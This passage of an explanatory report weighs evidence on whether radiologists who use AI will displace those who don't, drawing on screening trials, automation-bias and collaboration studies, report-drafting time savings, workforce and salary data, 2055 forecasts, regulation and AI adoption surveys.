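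The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not make this rate appreciably worse, and it succeeded. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until a later screening or never caused trouble. They were mainly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early may still help the women who had them, though the trial has not yet shown how much.

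It also had no group in which AI read alone, so it can't show that a radiologist with AI does better than AI alone. It compares two ways of organising a screening programme. The improvement could come from the marks, the risk scores or the instruction to call back the riskiest women. Most of the saving comes from dropping the second reader, so it wouldn't apply to a clinic where one radiologist already reads each mammogram.

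### An experiment in which AI did not help

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested radiologists working with AI more directly. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with nothing else, some with the AI's estimated probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that Langlotz helped develop.

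On its own, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing a patient's clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing CheXpert's predictions did not, on average, even though it moved their estimates about 18% closer to CheXpert's. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when CheXpert gave a condition a probability near zero and reduced it when the probability was intermediate, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues first released the paper in July 2023, and the average effect is still indistinguishable from zero in the August 2026 version.

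They trace the problem to two mistakes. First, radiologists gave the AI too little weight. When its prediction by itself justified multiplying the odds of disease by ten, they multiplied them by less than two. Second, they treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its prediction was based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, and the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, the radiologist counts it twice. Radiologists who made only the first mistake would still get some benefit from AI, but double counting can make them worse off than they would be without it.

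The experiment nevertheless supports part of Langlotz's premise. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal decision-maker with both the radiologist's unaided estimate and the AI's prediction would achieve an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists therefore had information that the AI's prediction lacked, but they couldn't combine the two.

A newer model might give different results, and so might more practice, because the radiologists saw only fifty example cases before they began. Results also varied a lot between radiologists. 48% of them improved with AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis by Daniel Martin, shows that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. This variation counts against the displacement claim, which treats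 using AI as what determines who gets replaced.

### Automation bias

Radiologists can also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over their own better judgment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

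Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done unaided. In a later University of Nottingham study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less closely.

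False alarms did less harm. The readers were better at clearing normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. But in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks on brain scans cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the ratings of very experienced readers did not change.

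The Nottingham result calls into question the nodule example's assumption that the radiologist still finds all 45 of the nodules that the AI misses. If the lack of an AI mark makes the radiologist lose the same proportion of finds as in Nottingham, the radiologist will miss about 20 of the 45. The pair then beats the AI alone only if the radiologist wrongly dismisses fewer than 25 of the AI's 95 finds, or about 26%. This is only a rough guide, because the Nottingham study used mammograms rather than CT scans and had only ten readers.

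Laboratory studies may also distort what happens at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test with 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%. But when radiologists had read the same mammograms in routine screening, sensitivity was 61% and specificity 98%. Radiologists flag mammograms much more readily in a test with so many cancers, and the AI, which was set for ordinary screening, seems to have brought them closer to their usual threshold.

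One defence, which Xiao Wenbo favours, is for radiologists to make up their own minds before seeing the AI's result. The Swedish trial did this, and Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends it for trainees, who might otherwise never develop some skills. Another is to keep the AI's result from the radiologists altogether. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. Any mammogram above a set score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This arrangement, in which the screening programme uses AI without the first readers using it themselves, outperformed conventional screening.

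### When AI alone does better

Langlotz accepts that AI alone sometimes does better than a physician with AI. In *Curtis P. Langlotz's responses to interview questions from Tal Behar*, an undated interview for a medical conference, he mentions two recent but unnamed studies with this result, one on difficult diagnoses in general and one in radiology. He says such results are often due to "suboptimal collaboration between AI and humans", and that there is much to learn about how the two should interact.

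The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues fits his description of the radiology study, though it may not be the one he meant. When the AI gave a condition a very low probability, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When its prediction was uncertain, the radiologists did better. The researchers calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. For one common finding, radiologists would still take part in about half of the cases if the harm from a missed diagnosis were great enough. The researchers concluded that radiologists should mostly work "next to" AI rather than with it.

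Langlotz's explanation is plausible. The ideal combination beat the AI, so better collaboration could have improved the results, and few doctors have learned how to collaborate with AI. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of physicians had received no training about AI, and only 11% had received a lot. But the ideal combination was a statistical formula that used the radiologist's unaided estimate. A hospital could, in principle, have software combine the two estimates and never show the radiologist the AI's answer. The radiologist would still be useful, but would not be using AI in the way Langlotz has in mind.

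The explanation also needs a test, because otherwise it can be used to excuse any bad result. A good test would compare AI alone, radiologists alone, and radiologists with AI, both before and after the radiologists are trained on where that system fails. All would read the same new cases, and the researchers would count false alarms as well as missed disease. If the trained radiologists with AI did better than the AI alone, Langlotz would be right. If they improved but still did worse than the AI alone, they had been working with it poorly before the training, but they would still be making its results worse. Researchers would also have to repeat the test as models improve, since a better model leaves less for a radiologist to add.

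Experience with AI may not be enough to make radiologists better at using it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that somebody should talk to radiologists who accept 99 out of 100 results from a system that is right 95% of the time, since that suggests they aren't checking carefully enough.

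### Speed

An employer might also prefer radiologists who use AI if it makes them faster, even if they are no more accurate. Whether AI saves time depends on the kind of tool. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz said that detection tools "can slow radiology down", as can *triage tools*, which move scans with a suspected urgent finding to the front of the queue. Radiologists have to check whether each detection is real. He expects radiologists to save quite a bit of time with *report drafting*, in which AI writes a first version of the report for them to edit and sign.

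The measurements mostly support Langlotz on detection. In a study of 12 radiologists reported in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, accuracy improved with AI, and there was no evidence of a change in reading time. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took 4% longer with AI. In the Nottingham study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no AI marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

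In the pulmonary embolism study, each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, but the total number of scans rose by only 16% and the time per diagnosis stayed about the same. The hospitals had apparently given these scans to fewer radiologists, and it's hard to say how much AI had to do with that.

The best measured result for AI-drafted reports comes from Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in and around Chicago. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested an in-house model that drafts reports for X-rays of any part of the body. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the model. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. At that rate, a radiologist could report about 18% more X-rays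 in the same time.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the AI-drafted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. They also edited the drafts before signing them. The edits typically amounted to about 31% of the draft's length in words for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays.

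The study was not randomised and involved at most a couple of dozen radiologists, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The margin of error runs from about 8 to 51 seconds. Colleagues who did not use the model did not change speed over the same period, which makes it less likely that something else caused the improvement. The study covered only X-rays, and the saving may be different for CT and MRI reports.

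Drafts may also help less experienced radiologists write better reports. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, reports that junior radiologists wrote from AI drafts scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for reports they wrote from scratch. Rad AI says its product saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. This proportion is similar to Northwestern's, but it is a vendor's figure for a different task. The product writes the concluding summary from what the radiologist has dictated and does not interpret the image.

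Drafting is therefore the use of AI that best fits the displacement claim, since radiologists who use it can do more work of the same quality. When Behar asked Langlotz whether he still believed his forecast, he said yes. He then said that drafting would reduce the need for radiologists, but that growth in scanning would more than make up for it. "No radiologist will be displaced by these technologies," he added. He may have meant that colleagues who use AI, rather than the technologies themselves, will displace radiologists. But if scanning grows that fast, radiologists who don't use drafting will keep their work too.

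## Radiologists' jobs and their use of AI, 2016 to 2026

The United States has more radiologists now than when Hinton advised people to stop training them. Researchers at the Neiman Health Policy Institute, part of the American College of Radiology, counted 30,723 in Medicare's records in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17%, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). A Yale team using other federal data found slower growth, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022. The population grew almost as fast, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

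Neither count covers the full period from 2016 to 2026. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, who puts growth over the past ten years at about 10%. The three figures imply different rates of growth, but all of them support the survival claim.

Hospitals have also kept adding training places, which new doctors get through an annual match. AuntMinnie (2026) gives the number on offer each year:

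| Training places | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic radiology | 1,129 | 1,149 | 1,162 | 1,208 | 1,239 |
| Interventional radiology | 168 | 176 | 188 | 202 | 238 |

The record 1,208 places in 2025 were all in diagnostic radiology, the branch that mainly reads scans. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 article for the magazine Works in Progress, Mousa mistakenly describes them as covering all radiology specialties. Interventional radiologists use imaging to guide procedures, so their jobs are a poor test of Hinton's prediction.

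Fewer people applied to radiology programmes in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that hype about AI might discourage students. Programmes still filled about 98% of their diagnostic places, compared with nearly all in 2022.

The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to a Medscape study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Mousa gives $520,000 for 2025, but this is probably the previous year's pay, since a 9% rise to $571,000 implies that radiologists earned about $524,000 the year before. Mousa's figure is 48% higher than the average in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so most of the increase was inflation.

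Vacancy figures are less reliable. RadBoard.io, a recruitment site for radiologists, counted 7,469 openings in May 2026, of which 1,470 were more than 60 days old. An earlier version of the same article in Fortune (2026) gave about 4,333 for March. Openings are unlikely to have risen by 72% in two months, so the two figures were probably counted differently. In 2023, 69% of US radiologists surveyed said their organisation was understaffed, compared with 67% the year before (Radiology Business, *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*).

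Some news stories about Hinton's prediction cite a shortage of radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, although his prediction was about radiologists. In November 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Patrick O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) opened with his advice and then reported that the San Francisco Bay Area was about 600 technologists short. The shortage is real. AuntMinnie's *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments* puts the vacancy rate for CT technologists at a record 19.4% in 2025, but a lack of technologists doesn't show whether AI can read a scan.

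### Forecasts to 2055, and the British shortage

The Neiman Institute expects the US shortage of radiologists to last for decades. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* starts from 37,482 radiologists in 2023, which is higher than the institute's earlier count for that year. It projects 47,119 by 2055 (up 26%) if the number of training places stays at its 2024 level, and 52,591 (up 40%) if that number keeps growing. A companion study projects that imaging will grow by 17% to 27%, depending on the type of scan, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*.

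The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by only 20.9% if they keep leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic and training places don't increase. Supply would then grow roughly as fast as demand, and the present gap between them would remain.

Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* reports that radiologists doubt anyone can forecast their job market 30 years ahead. An older British forecast supports their doubt. Clinical Services Journal's *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe* gave a forecast that the country would be 44% short of radiologists by 2025. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the actual shortfall at 32%, though a change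 in the College's method may explain some of the difference.

The British shortage of radiologists is still growing. It was 29% in 2024, and the College forecasts that it will reach 40% by 2030. The number of senior radiologists in the National Health Service, measured as full-time posts, rose by 3.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, while the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, rose by 5.9% a year. Young doctors don't seem to have been deterred, as each training place had 11 applicants in 2025, up from about four in 2013.

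The College's shortfall is its estimate of how many more radiologists the country needs for safe and effective care, and hospitals have not necessarily advertised those jobs. In 2025, 38% of radiology departments had a hiring freeze at some point, twice the share in 2024. Departments spent £362 million on overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to get scans read, enough to pay for more full-time radiologists than the shortfall. A country can therefore need more radiologists without hiring them, and a tight budget could give hospitals a reason to try AI instead.

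### Why demand held

AI models that beat radiologists in published tests have existed since 2017. In the article, Mousa tries to explain why hospitals kept hiring radiologists anyway. Most of the models were narrow, and about 60% dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A model's accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data its developers had not used. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

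This part of the explanation has dated fastest, since the Chinese model RADAR is much broader and lost little accuracy at other hospitals.

Regulation and insurance are stronger obstacles. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears assistive tools if they perform as well as products already on the market, and a physician must still read the scan. The maker of an autonomous tool also has to prove that it will reject scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one of them calls its clause "Absolute AI Exclusion". Gans thinks the insurers are worried about a real risk, because one faulty program can harm many patients. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. These rules protect radiologists' jobs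 even where the software is good enough to read scans alone, but the government and insurers could change them.

Radiologists do more than interpret images. A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent 36% of their time on interpretation. In the British census, reporting takes up 48% of their time, and much of the rest goes to teaching, advising other doctors and meetings about patients' treatment. If AI took over all the reporting in Britain and nothing else changed, the remaining work would occupy only about half as many radiologists. Those who work from home for companies that read scans remotely probably do little besides reporting, which the averages don't show.

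Faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on X-rays and 98% more productive on CT within a year. According to Mousa, nobody laid off radiologists. The typical time to report an emergency patient's X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38. From 2000 to 2008, scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%.

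Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When something gets cheaper or faster, people may use so much more of it that the work involved increases. But scanners were improving over the same years, so faster reporting probably caused only part of the growth. The film example shows that radiologists' jobs can survive a large jump in productivity, but not that such a jump will always create enough new scans to keep them busy.

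### Scans against speed

The number of radiologists needed equals the number of scans divided by the number each radiologist can read. If scans rise by 25% and output per radiologist rises by 15%, the need for radiologists rises by about 9% (1.25 ÷ 1.15 = 1.087). If output rises by 25% too, the need stays the same. If it rises by 40%, the need falls by 11% despite the extra scans.

Langlotz expects the first of these outcomes, in which growth in scanning outweighs the time saved by report drafting. Whether he is right depends on how fast scanning grows, and the available growth rates are very different. Suppose report drafting lets every radiologist read 18% more scans, as it might for X-rays at Northwestern, and that this happens only once:

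| Growth in scans | Rate per year | Time needed to absorb the 18% gain |
|---|---|---|
| US CT scans, Neiman projection to 2055 | 0.7% | 22 years |
| US caseloads, 2018 to early 2025 | 3.2% | 5 years |
| UK complex scans, 2020 to 2025 | 5.9% | 3 years |

If CT use keeps growing at its recent rate, Langlotz's claim seems likely to hold for a tool like this. If it grows at the slower rate the Neiman Institute projects, one moderately useful tool would cover most of the extra CT work for a generation. AI would threaten radiologists most if scanning grew slowly, yet people who cite the institute's forecast as proof that radiologists have nothing to fear are relying on that slow growth.

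The table is too pessimistic for two reasons. First, drafting speeds up only reporting. If reporting takes 48% of a radiologist's time, an 18% gain in reporting speed raises total output by about 8%, and the waits would be less than half as long. Second, Langlotz expects radiologists to use the time saved to reduce burnout. If they work less intensely instead of reading more scans, the need for radiologists doesn't fall. His expectation seems optimistic for the United States, where caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025 and Jeff Chang, a former radiologist who co-founded Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that payment per scan keeps falling.

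The table also assumes a one-time gain in productivity. If AI made radiologists 6% more productive every year, their productivity would grow faster than scanning, even at Britain's rate of growth.

### AI without a radiologist

The calculation doesn't hold if some scans don't need a radiologist. The FDA has cleared a few systems for use without a physician looking at the image. Mousa's example is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. The patient must be an adult who hasn't already been diagnosed with this damage, and the software has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Its maker promises to pay for damages if the software makes a mistake when a clinic has followed the rules. But radiologists don't usually read eye photographs, so this system hasn't taken work from them.

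Some hospital leaders want to go further and replace radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," said Mitchell Katz, the chief executive of New York City's public hospital system. *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece in AuntMinnie, quotes him and argues that AI is not ready to replace radiologists in any meaningful way. According to the piece, leaders who share his view cite cost savings and better results in breast screening. The Swedish trial doesn't settle whether AI can replace radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

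David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of New York City and was on the same panel as Katz, later said that people had misrepresented his position. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, he had claimed only that AI correctly reads 99.97% of scans in "low-risk patients who have an essentially negative scan".

Taken literally, that figure can't help anyone decide whether to let AI read scans alone, because a program that called every scan normal would be right about every normal scan and miss every cancer. Lubarsky may have meant that 99.97% of the scans AI labels normal are normal. That would be impressive, at three mistakes in 10,000, but a hospital would also need to know how many scans the AI labels normal. If it could safely clear half of all screening mammograms, radiologists could lose a lot of work even if AI never made a difficult diagnosis.

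Radiologists' organisations would rather change the job than give up reading scans. The American College of Radiology's *When the Price of Labor and the Product Diverge* recommends that radiologists use AI to improve patients' care as well as their own speed, for example by adding measurements and making reports more standardised. Rad AI's chief medical information officer, Andrew Del Gaizo, also predicts that radiologists' role will change and that they won't be replaced. He and the College both have an interest in that outcome, as Katz has in lower costs.

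### How many radiologists use AI

By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and around three-quarters of them were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Clearance allows a company to sell a device, but it doesn't mean that any hospital has bought it or that radiologists pay attention to it.

Surveys show less use of AI than the number of products might suggest, and their figures vary. In the American College of Radiology's 2020 survey, about a third of US radiologists used AI. According to *Radiologists Eye AI*, many of them may have meant the older computer-aided detection software for mammograms, in which case the real figure would be lower. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a 2022 survey in which 44% of 491 respondents used AI imaging tools for patients, but the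 respondents included hospital managers and IT staff. Mousa cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI in 2024. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that 47% of 215 breast specialists said they had introduced AI for finding cancer.

Regular use is less common. In a 2025 survey of 708 radiologists in 50 countries, 57% said they did not use AI routinely, according to HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists*. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* reports that of 232 radiologists in the Italian region of Lombardy who answered a 2024 survey, 36% used AI every day, 39% did not, and 25% weren't sure. That uncertainty makes it hard to divide radiologists into users and non-users. The paper doesn't explain it, but perhaps AI was running inside their scanners or sorting their queue without their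 noticing.

Even radiologists who have a tool may not rely on it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists trusted software for detecting bleeding in the brain when it disagreed with their first impression, and about half trusted it when it agreed. Software can't improve radiologists' diagnoses much if they trust it only when it agrees with them.

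The share of British radiology departments with AI rose from 69% in 2024 to 75% in 2025, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. Most used it to help interpret images. Among those that did, 73% said it made no difference to their workload, 15% said it added work and 13% said it reduced it. Every hospital in Northern Ireland uses AI, but no head of department there reported any effect on workload. One radiologist told the Royal College that AI slowed down reporting on strokes because it was often wrong and radiologists then had to explain why in their reports. This fits what Langlotz told Imaging Technology News about detection tools.

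Report drafting had the best results, but only 11% of British departments used it, and 24% of those said it reduced their workload. The census asked about the previous 12 months, so some of the tools were new and may become more useful. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that the tools American radiologists use need extensive checking and aren't yet easing workloads.

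A very broad definition of use gives a much higher number. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians across all specialties used AI, up from 38% in 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. The most common uses were summarising medical research and writing notes. By this definition, a radiologist who asks a chatbot to summarise a paper counts as a user, but no employer would replace a radiologist for not doing that.

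### Have users replaced non-users?

People most often cite headcounts, vacancies and average salaries in favour of Langlotz's forecast. These figures don't separate radiologists who use AI from those who don't, so they can't show whether users have taken work, pay or contracts from non-users.

Some non-users could be among the radiologists who have left the profession. But the share of American radiologists leaving each year had already risen from 1.1% to 2.0% between 2014 and 2019, when few of them used AI. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, fewer radiologists read the scans for blood clots after AI arrived. Work therefore shifted between colleagues, though perhaps for reasons other than AI, and radiologists who stop reading one type of scan can still keep their jobs.

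A shortage of radiologists would protect those who don't use AI from being replaced, even if AI gave its users a large advantage. Suppose a hospital has ten posts but only eight radiologists, four of whom use AI and read 18% more scans than the others. Together, the eight do the work of 8.7 non-users. The hospital still has more work than they can do, so it has no reason to dismiss anyone. It may pay the AI users more if it pays by the scan, but the other four will keep their jobs until there are enough radiologists for the hospital to choose between them.

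There may eventually be no radiologists left who don't use AI. American radiologists increasingly work for large groups. The average practice with radiologists had 9.7 of them in 2014 and 17.9 in 2023. A large practice can install AI for all its radiologists at once, which would leave no one there without AI and no way to test Langlotz's forecast within that practice.

The number of practices made up only of radiologists fell by 31% between 2014 and 2023, and larger organisations absorbed many small ones. Many radiologists from the small practices changed employer. If the larger organisations also have more AI, these mergers could make it look as if radiologists who use AI are replacing those who don't. But the American College of Radiology attributes the mergers to falling payments, reporting requirements and the advantage of size in negotiating with insurers.

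Displacement may still happen first through competition between practices. In September 2026, Here & Now's *How AI is reshaping radiology* covered new "AI-native" practices, which claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. If these practices can read scans faster or more cheaply, they could win hospital contracts from practices that don't use AI. This would count as displacement only if the radiologists who lost the contracts ended up with less work or lower pay. While thousands of posts are open, those radiologists are more likely to find another job, possibly at the practice that won the contract, where they would start using AI.
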